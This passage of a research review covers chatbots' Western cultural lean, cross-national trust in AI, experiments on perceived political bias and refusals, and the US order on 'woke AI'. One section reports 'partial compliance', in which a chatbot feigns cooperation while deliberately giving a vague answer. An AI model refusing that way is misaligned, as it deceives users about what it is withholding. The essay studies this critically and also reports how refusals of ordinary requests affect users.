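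Tao and colleagues placed five versions of OpenAI's GPT on a map of cultural values with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five versions leaned towards self-expression. Their positions varied more on the religious axis, with no trend over time.

Both teams also told the models which country's views to give. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. A model given such an instruction may also produce a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. About 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, the same share as in the United States.

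### Newer models and a shakier ruler

The Western lean persists in the models that researchers have mapped since. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Chinese models Qwen2.5 and Yi, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in its self-expressive half. Having a Chinese developer made little difference on that axis, where the largest of the three Qwen models scored 3.38 and GPT-4o scored 3.66. However, most of the twelve models were small or old, and none was as recent as those in the midterm election test.

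The two models without a position on the map had refused too many questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused the questions on whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT refused the one about national pride. Like the American political quizzes, the map cannot place models that refuse too many questions, so it leaves out AceGPT, the one model made for Arabic speakers.

Nguyen and Ahmad also tested how steady the positions were. They put each question to each model in thirty wordings, varying the tone and the description of the imaginary respondent, and then repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. They divided the sum of the two kinds of variation by the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1, meaning that noise outweighed the differences between models, in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). A change of tone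 alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which covered five leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, those tests failed in three ways: the models' answers were unstable, their answers on some values did not predict their answers on others, and prompts did not reliably steer them toward a chosen culture.

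These results rule out fine rankings, such as a claim that Claude is more Dutch than Danish, but they cast less doubt on the broad finding that the models lean Western. The ratio divides by the difference between models, so it rises when models resemble one another, even if all of them are culturally far from Jordan. The friendly and combative tones also pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values, so the choice of tone probably did not create the Western lean.

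The language of a question seems to affect a chatbot's answer more than it once did. When Durmus and colleagues questioned a 2023 Anthropic model in Russian, it still answered more like Americans than Russians. But in *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages and 14 political topics, the position that models treated as neutral shifted with the language. No language had a fixed lean, since a gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. A company can therefore write one policy for everyone and still unintentionally give Hindi and English speakers different middle grounds.

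Ignorance alone doesn't explain the Western default. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between countries in models' internal workings with those in the World Values Survey, for 903 pairs of countries. The distances in the models matched the survey at least as well as geographical distance did. The models hold some knowledge of how Jordanians and Finns differ, but they don't use much of it unless asked.

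### Varied people, similar answers

National averages don't show how much people within a country disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured these disagreements among 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. For each request they prepared one balanced reply and two that leaned towards opposite values. To illustrate such a contrast, they imagine someone telling a chatbot about a loss. In one reply, the chatbot hopes that the person's faith will bring them strength, and in another it reminds them that healing takes time.

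Each participant saw 20 of the requests and chose a favourite from four replies to each, the fourth being an ordinary reply from a Llama model. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and used GPT-4o to classify which values each answer favoured. On replies the researchers had also labelled, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 80–91% of the time.

In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies and spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of the human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than all 21 models.

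That 59% is probably somewhat too high. About 70% of the requests dealt with these two axes, so a participant's score on each is based on perhaps seven choices, and a few chance picks could move it well away from their real preference. The models' scores vary less by chance because they average over many more answers. But chance would scatter people's scores in both directions, so it can't explain why those scores centred on "balanced" while the models' scores all sat to one side.

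The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded replies. In English, on average only 15% of sets of four answers to the same request contained at least one traditional reply. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values".

Differences in values within countries may matter more to the argument about backlash than differences between countries. A company that replaced its single policy with one for each country would still give devout and secular Brazilians the same default. Zhang and colleagues intended their work as a basis for pluralistic alignment, or training models to serve people with differing values.

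### Indian writers and American suggestions

A model's values can also affect people who never ask it for opinions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024; published at a 2025 conference) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

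The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. No Indian who wrote without AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays by Indians who had the suggestions. The writing style also changed. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without help described earthen lamps, worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. A comparable essay written with suggestions described family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

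To measure the change, the researchers turned each essay into numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the Indian and American essays were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see which group had moved, they compared essays by Indians who had suggestions with essays by Americans who had none, and then the reverse. AI moved Indian essays towards unaided American writing about twice as much as it moved American essays towards unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails to the boss, which named no foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

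The evidence on what people chose to write about is much weaker. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the share who wrote about Christmas barely changed.

In a typical task, the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans accepted 19%, even though the Indians had to edit suggestions more often and each one sped them up less. Many of the Indians may have welcomed help with a second language. The researchers didn't ask how participants felt about the suggestions, but if a foreign default drove people away immediately, one would expect the Indians to have accepted fewer than the Americans.

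### Trust is high in countries far from Western values

There is still reason to expect cultural distance to cause distrust. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 70% of respondents to the Edelman Trust Barometer are reluctant or unwilling to trust anyone who differs from them in values, culture, beliefs about the facts or ways of solving problems. That question was about people, though, and national polls about AI show a very different pattern.

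The starkest contrast comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025.

| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use | Trust CEOs to tell the truth about generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% | 83% |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 24% | 54% |
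| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 46% | 32% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% | 27% |

If cultural distance determined how much people trust chatbots, Americans should be near the top of this table and Chinese people near the bottom. Brazil is a less clear test because Durmus and colleagues found that opinions in some South American countries were fairly close to their model's responses.

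Larger surveys show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, only 40–48% trusted it. Several of the high-trust countries are in the part of the world that Tao and colleagues found culturally furthest from GPT. Online surveys in poorer countries overrepresent young, urban and educated people, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

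A 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, also included in the Index, found the most excitement about AI in China and Indonesia. People in English-speaking and European countries tended to be less excited and more nervous.

### What else could produce this pattern

These polls count against a simple link between cultural distance and distrust, but they can't show that distance has no effect. Edelman asked about trust in "artificial intelligence", which could mean a chatbot, a factory robot or a medical scanner. Someone might trust all of these and still dislike ChatGPT's answers about marriage.

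Chinese respondents were also probably thinking of Chinese products. This would explain China's high score if Chinese models had Chinese values, but Nguyen and Ahmad found Qwen and Yi on the same side of the map as GPT. They tested small versions of those models, which may answer differently from the apps that people in China use. Domestic models also don't explain Nigeria's score well, because most chatbot users there presumably use a foreign one.

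Economic hopes probably affect trust in AI more than cultural distance does. In Edelman's poll, 65% of low-income Americans expected that generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 36% of low-income Chinese. Stanford HAI reports that 67% of Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60% of Nigerians, Indians and Mexicans expect it to create more jobs than it destroys. Workers who expect AI to bring them better jobs have a reason to trust it regardless of how it answers questions about religion.

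Trust in institutions follows the same pattern. The countries in the table above rank in the same order by trust in CEOs as by trust in AI. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 76% of Indonesians and 81% of Singaporeans. People who trust the companies that build AI and the officials who oversee it have less need to judge the product for themselves.

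Some of the gap may come from how people answer polls. Among respondents who said they trusted AI, 85% in China and 48% in the United States also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not. People in China may see no conflict between the two statements, or they may be more inclined to agree with any statement in a poll, in which case the 87% figure overstates their trust.

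The gap in trust was already wide in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The changes Edelman reports imply that about 78% of Chinese people and 30% of Americans trusted AI then. Over the next two years, trust rose in all five countries, by 14 points in Brazil and 9 in China but only 2 in the United States. If contact with Western-leaning chatbots caused distrust in more culturally distant countries, we would expect trust to have risen less in Brazil than in the United States, although much else changed in those years too.

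Cultural distance could still lower trust without showing up in these comparisons. If high hopes would have put Nigerian trust at 90% and a foreign-sounding chatbot cut it to 80%, Nigeria would still rank far above Germany. To find such an effect, researchers would have to compare people within one country, recording each person's values, which chatbot they use and how much they trust it. Zhang and colleagues had data on the values of 15,000 people, and a question about trust would have made their survey a direct test.

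### Asking users about respect

Few studies ask people directly whether a chatbot respects their culture or religion. The nearest large one is *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), by van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google, who point to a lack of evidence on attitudes around the world. They asked 5,629 people in 13 countries what AI should never depict, which doesn't measure how existing chatbots treat people. Asked to choose the three kinds of identity most important to their culture, 48% of respondents included religion or tradition, more than chose any other. The share ranged from 32% in Italy and South Korea to 68% in Indonesia, excluding Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Religion is also one of the main subjects on which Zhang and colleagues found models leaning away from many of their users, so it is a likely source of offence.

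*How users are impacted around the world by AI's cultural gaps* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a survey in which many people said they had to switch from their own language to English to use AI, and some said that it had violated their cultural norms. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The language complaint is also partly about quality, and a company could fix it without changing its value policy.

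People may not want a chatbot to share their values in the way the maps imply. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) reports preliminary evidence from two surveys that people draw on their own culture's view of the self and its surroundings when they imagine an ideal AI. Some might consider a chatbot good if it defers to them, regardless of how it would answer a questionnaire about abortion.

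The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that its respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots. Bad experiences also seem to be uncommon. When Edelman asked people who use generative AI whether they had personally had a very bad experience with it, only 18% of those who reject its growing use said yes, as did 8% of those who embrace it. However, users probably wouldn't count a slightly condescending answer about their faith as a very bad experience.

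## Experiments on what perceived bias and refusals do to trust

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of a chatbot's perceived bias on trust, unlike comparisons between countries. Several teams have run such experiments on political bias, and others have run them on refusals.

### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond when told that a chatbot is biased against their party. Around New Year 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had told the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists'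 view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **No warning:** a blank waiting screen.
- **General caution:** a note that no AI system is perfectly neutral, which didn't mention left or right.
- **Party warning:** a statement that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted against the participant's side. Republicans read about progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites.
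- **Party warning with Altman:** a similar statement, plus facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

The researchers gave all four groups the same model with the same instructions and did not vary how biased its answers were. Any difference between the groups therefore stemmed from what people had read about ChatGPT.

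Participants rated how strongly they held the belief from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation.

| Screen | Average fall in agreement with the belief | Compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Party warning | 0.93 | 23% smaller |
| Party warning with Altman | 0.86 | 28% smaller |

The general warning made almost no difference. With the margin of error, the 28% figure could be as low as 16% or as high as 40%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning.

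The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, although more Republicans already thought ChatGPT was biased against them. The effects were also similar for people who had trusted AI beforehand and those who hadn't. In the transcripts, participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they were no more likely to dismiss the chatbot.

### A much smaller fall in trust

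DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked participants how much they trusted AI chatbots "like ChatGPT" to give them reliable information on topics they cared about. They report the change as a standardized difference, *d*, which compares the gap between two groups with how much individuals vary:

*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation.

The strongest warning had an effect of *d* = −0.10. If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unwarned group to about the 46th. The warning had a larger effect on willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions on economic and political issues (*d* = −0.20, or about the 42nd percentile) and on how persuasive people found the conversation (*d* = −0.31, or about the 38th).

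The wording of the questions probably explains part of this pattern. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT is biased against Republicans has good reason to discount what it says about tax cuts, but much less reason to doubt what it says about back pain. The critics' argument depends on distrust spreading from politics to the product as a whole, and here it spread only slightly.

The results also show that a few paragraphs of criticism can reduce a chatbot's influence even when its answers stay the same. The criticism's factual claims about Altman were all true. A company with a strictly neutral value policy could still lose influence this way if prominent people kept calling its product biased.

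The experiment could overstate or understate the warning's effect in everyday use. Participants had read the warning minutes earlier, so it was fresher in their minds than a news story from last month would be. But they read it only once, while someone who regularly follows political news may see the same accusation every week. ChatGPT was also trying to change participants' minds in all four groups, which it doesn't normally do when someone asks about rent control.

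### Changing the chatbot's sources

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. In the first of two studies, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, checked four with one bot and four with the other, and then rated them all again. The researchers never described the bots as liberal or conservative, but they named typical sources for each, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

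Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when participants saw the bot as politically opposed to them. True headlines that were politically distant from the participant gained less trust when the bot was distant too, but the bot's perceived politics otherwise made no difference. Participants also followed the bots when the bots were wrong.

A visible slant therefore reduced these bots' influence less than the warnings reduced ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that people give up trust in a headline more easily than an economic belief of their own. Another is that nobody had warned them to be careful. But He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, and people can accept a source's judgment of a headline even if they dislike the source.

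### Chatbots that support a party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with an explicit party affiliation. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue, wrote down their view, and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs could be assigned a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

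The experiment mainly tested whether such conversations reduce hostility between the parties. The researchers had not planned in advance to analyse trust in AI, so that result deserves somewhat less weight. The table compares each kind of chatbot with one from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Satisfaction and willingness are on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Trust in AI | Satisfaction with the discussion | Willingness to discuss politics with that party's supporters |
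|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Of the three chatbots, people most trusted the one that belonged to the other party and disagreed with them, which suggests that they don't distrust a chatbot simply for being on the other side. Trust was lowest when the chatbot's opinion didn't fit its party, and Kim and colleagues think this mismatch was the cause. A Republican chatbot that argues for gun control may strike people as fake, whether or not they agree with it.

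The agreeing chatbot from the other party also shows that people can enjoy a conversation without trusting the technology. Of the three chatbots, it reduced satisfaction the least, but it reduced trust nearly as much as the one that disagreed with its own side.

Most commercial chatbots don't claim a party affiliation, so the result applies to them only indirectly. It may matter more for chatbots sold as conservative, which still leaned left in the Washington Post's test. If Kim and colleagues are right, customers may find a left-leaning answer from one of these more suspicious than the same answer from a chatbot with no declared politics.

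The comparison also lacks a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell whether the other three lowered trust or whether a friendly chatbot from one's own party raised it. When the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, most of the effects on political attitudes had disappeared, but this survey didn't measure trust.

### Agreement, disagreement and balance

A smaller experiment did include a balanced chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Depending on the group, the chatbot always agreed with the student, always disagreed, or gave one argument for the student's view and one against. Each student then discussed the same question with a person before rating the chatbot on a seven-point trust scale,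 which covered matters such as whether its advice seemed credible and free of a hidden agenda.

The balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, the agreeing one 5.17 and the disagreeing one 4.56. The balanced and agreeing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the disagreeing one, but Song and colleagues report no significant difference between the first two. The published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.4 points on that 0.32-point gap, so the data are consistent with a clear advantage for balance, no difference, or a slight advantage for agreement.

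Even so, this is the most direct test here of whether a uniform policy costs trust. The balanced chatbot treated everyone alike, while the agreeing one adapted to each student's opinion. The agreeing chatbot didn't clearly win, as it should have if people trusted only chatbots that shared their views. But each group had fewer than 30 members, the model was the very old GPT-3.5, and the researchers acknowledge that few people build their identity around this question. Students might have reacted differently to a balanced answer about abortion.

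Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, but it changed the most minds. After talking to it, 59% had moved away from their original position, compared with 31% after talking to the balanced one. This shows that low trust and high influence can go together. It doesn't contradict the finding that a warning makes ChatGPT less persuasive, since only the disagreeing chatbot argued solely against the student.

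Some of the distrust may have come from a flaw in the design. The disagreeing chatbot had to oppose whatever the student said, so if the student adopted its view, it had to change sides. Two students complained that it changed its opinions, and three found it pushy or rigid. As with the Republican chatbot that sounds like a Democrat, seeming insincere may have reduced trust more than the opinions themselves did.

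### Choosing a like-minded chatbot

People may behave differently when they can choose their own chatbot. In their second study, He and colleagues let 293 Americans choose between the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

Most people on both sides therefore chose the bot closer to their own politics, though more than a third of conservatives did not. Political sympathy can't fully explain the choices, because three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot. They may have thought its news sources were more reliable. The study also can't show whether people prefer a like-minded chatbot to a neutral one, because participants had no neutral option.

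He and colleagues also cite preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand on X, where users can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Republicans tended to pick Grok over Perplexity, which is more neutral. This real-world behaviour fits the idea that people seek out a sympathetic chatbot. But Elon Musk owns both X and Grok, and some Republicans may choose Grok because they like him or because they see it so often on the site.

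These choices seem to conflict with the survey in which both parties rated neutral answers above slanted ones. Andrew Hall, one of that survey's authors, discusses the conflict in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, citing research in which users preferred personalized chatbots that shared their political views, even though they left users less informed. He suggests that people may want neutrality when they stop to think about it but still enjoy agreement in the moment.

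A simpler explanation is also reasonable. Participants in Hall's survey rated single answers, where one-sidedness is easy to spot, whereas people choosing a chatbot judge a brand or a list of sources. A better test would offer the same people neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning versions of one model, let them switch freely for several weeks, and record which version they used for which questions. The length would matter because people can tire of a chatbot that agrees with them. When an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable in April 2025, users soon complained and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update.

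### How a chatbot says no

A refusal can cause resentment even though it gives the user no answer to judge for slant. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a full answer with four ways of refusing. In the study, 480 Americans each rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings.

All the requests looked harmless, but participants imagined either an innocent or a malicious motive for each. In one, they asked for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes that could be used to offend particular groups. The chatbots answered requests with innocent motives and refused those with malicious ones for half the participants, and did the reverse for the other half.

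The chatbot refused in four ways. In a direct refusal, it declined without explanation. In an explained refusal, it gave a reason, and in a redirection, it offered related information instead. In what the researchers call partial compliance, it seemed to cooperate but gave a vague answer with nothing the user could act on. Asked about chemistry, for example, it might say that the outcome depends on temperature and surroundings.

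The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' estimates, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Likelihood of continuing to use the chatbot | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

A blunt refusal lowered participants' stated willingness to continue by about three points out of a possible six, and giving a reason restored less than one of them. The motive participants were imagining made little difference to their ratings overall. Their satisfaction depended far more on whether the reply matched their expectations, but that finding is less informative than it looks because the same person gave both ratings moments apart, and someone annoyed by a reply will probably mark it down on every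 scale.

Participants rated partial compliance best among the refusals, perhaps because many of them didn't recognize it as a refusal. That makes it risky to recommend to a company worried about trust, since a user who later learned that the chatbot had been vague on purpose might resent it more than an honest refusal. The researchers didn't measure trust, and they didn't tell participants about the tactic before collecting the ratings.

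Zheng and colleagues also tested nine existing models and found that they seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often ranked it last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Training may therefore push chatbots towards the style of refusal that users like least. A company could change its chatbot's style of refusal without changing which requests the chatbot refuses.

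The experimental setup probably affected the results in both directions. Participants were role-playing, so they lost nothing when refused and may have been less angry than someone with a deadline. But they also had to rate their frustration straight after each reply, which draws attention to annoyances that might otherwise pass in seconds.

### Wrong answers beat no answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals within a longer session. In February 2026, 599 Americans each put 18 general-knowledge questions to what looked like a working chatbot, but its replies had been prepared in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replies included correct answers, deliberately wrong answers and refusals. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two, and those in the other two groups saw four. Within each pair of groups,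 one got an explanation with every refusal and the other didn't.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2, while answers, right and wrong together, averaged about 3.4.

Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, with averages that work out at roughly 3.1 and 3.9, again on a five-point scale. But this doesn't mean they knew the answers were wrong. Many people seem to have preferred an answer they half believed to no answer at all. That is less perverse than preferring an answer they knew to be false, but perhaps more dangerous, because people act on what they half believe.

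Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting ignorance on some questions made a chatbot's other answers more credible. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than the answers of a chatbot that never refused.

The refusals did little harm to the chatbot's overall reputation. At the end of the session, participants rated it on 13 items, including trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The combined score didn't differ significantly between the five groups. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the chatbot that never refused, by 0.41 points out of a possible four. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so a company that cut refusals to please them would increase the risk to the users most likely to be misled.

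Nahar and colleagues left out politics, religion and other polarizing subjects, and the only reason their chatbot gave for refusing was that it was "unable to answer". Users are unlikely to take that as a moral judgement. Refusing to write a joke about a religion on the grounds that the request is offensive also implies a judgement of the person who asked. The researchers cite earlier work by Pasch, in which users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower than ordinary replies. The mild overall reaction in their own experiment may therefore not extend to the refusals that critics of chatbots complain about.

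### When explanations help

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants got two refusals in 18 questions. When they got four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that explanations make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

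Repetition could also explain the difference, since an excuse tends to sound worse the second time. The chatbot explained its refusals by saying either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information, so participants who got two explained refusals saw each reason once, and those who got four saw each twice. In Zheng and colleagues' study, half the replies each person saw were refusals of some kind, but only one refusal came with a reason, which was specific to the request. That explanation improved satisfaction, which suggests that variety and relevance may matter as well as frequency.

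Explanations seem to help most with the feeling that the company is hiding something. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a reason raised the perceived transparency of a refusal by about 1.5 points out of a possible six, twice as much as it raised satisfaction. Transparency could matter more than satisfaction to someone who suspects a political motive behind a refusal. But a reason can backfire if the user disagrees with it, and neither team tested explanations that appeal to contested values.

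### Satisfaction, trust, intentions and leaving

The experiments measured different outcomes, which often changed by very different amounts, so a low satisfaction score does not necessarily mean that people will leave.

| What the researchers varied | Satisfaction | Trust | Stated intention to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that ChatGPT is biased | Not measured | Slightly lower, for chatbots in general | Lower, for challenging one's own opinions |
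| Chatbot's party and opinion | Lower than with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party | Lower, most of all when party and opinion clashed | Not measured |
| Agreement, disagreement or balance | Not measured | Lower with constant disagreement | Not measured |
| Style of refusal | Much lower | Not measured | Much lower |
| Number of refusals | Much lower for the refused question | No clear change in a combined score | Part of the same combined score |

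The two refusal studies show how much the timing of the question matters. People who had just received a blunt refusal said they were unlikely to continue using the chatbot, but people who looked back on 18 replies, up to four of them refusals, rated it about as highly as people who had received no refusals. Regular users are more like the second group, since they have had months of useful answers as well as the occasional refusal. For them, the immediate reaction probably overstates the damage, unless the refusals keep occurring on the same subject or seem to be aimed at people like them.

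Stated intentions can also be narrow. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants said they were less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their political and economic opinions, but a person could give that up and still use it every day for work. The modest rise in interest that Westwood and his colleagues found when they told models to be neutral also came from survey answers.

None of these experiments measured whether people stop using a product. The participants had signed up to complete a study, and even those who chose between two fact-checkers did so once, for a set task, without giving up a product they already used. Until a company tests different value policies on its own customers, evidence on whether users leave must come from records of what they did when they had a reason to be angry.

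## How American politicians and voters responded to perceived bias

American politicians acted on complaints about "woke" chatbots without waiting for evidence on whether biased answers drive users away. The president issued an order in response in July 2025, and by autumn 2026 federal agencies were writing its requirements into their contracts. By then Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did, the opposite of what the complaints would suggest.

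### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". But the order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

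According to the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only models developed under two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into it.

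Developers may include such judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. Read literally, the exception may allow a model with an open political lean, although the ban on manipulating answers still applies. The order requires one neutral default for everyone who doesn't ask for a particular view, so it replaces one uniform policy with another.

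Trump gave three examples of bias. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, evidently a reference to Google's Gemini in early 2024. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third had answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These striking failures are little evidence of the everyday lean that readers saw in answers about policy, which is harder to summarize and probably harder to fix.

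### What vendors have to measure

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an email inbox. This minimum does not include a political test.

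An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for information such as the hidden instructions, the kinds of output that safety filters block, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the vendor's own bias test results. Vought's example of such a test is "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask the model for one speech in favour of raising the minimum wage and another against it, then compare their length, warmth and quality. The model fails the pair if it writes a stirring speech for one side and a lukewarm one for the other, or if it refuses one request.

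Vought set no pass mark or standard list of questions. Prompt pairs can also miss some bias, because a model could write equally good speeches for both sides and still give only left-leaning arguments when asked a neutral question about the minimum wage. The Washington Post found this kind of one-sidedness in the model behind ChatGPT.

*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to then, because the government buys so much that its rules can affect how companies build their products. It also noted that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. Lawfare published a critique objecting that the guidance let vendors evaluate themselves and exempted existing contracts. Many of those exemptions are temporary, since Vought told agencies to amend existing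 contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The objection to self-evaluation is stronger, because AI ratings of political bias can differ greatly from readers' ratings. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

### Three agencies, three versions

The Department of Energy went well beyond the minimum in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May. Its contract clause requires contractors to test for ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to recheck compliance every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, and the department can withhold payment if the contractor does not. The clause does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national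 laboratories.

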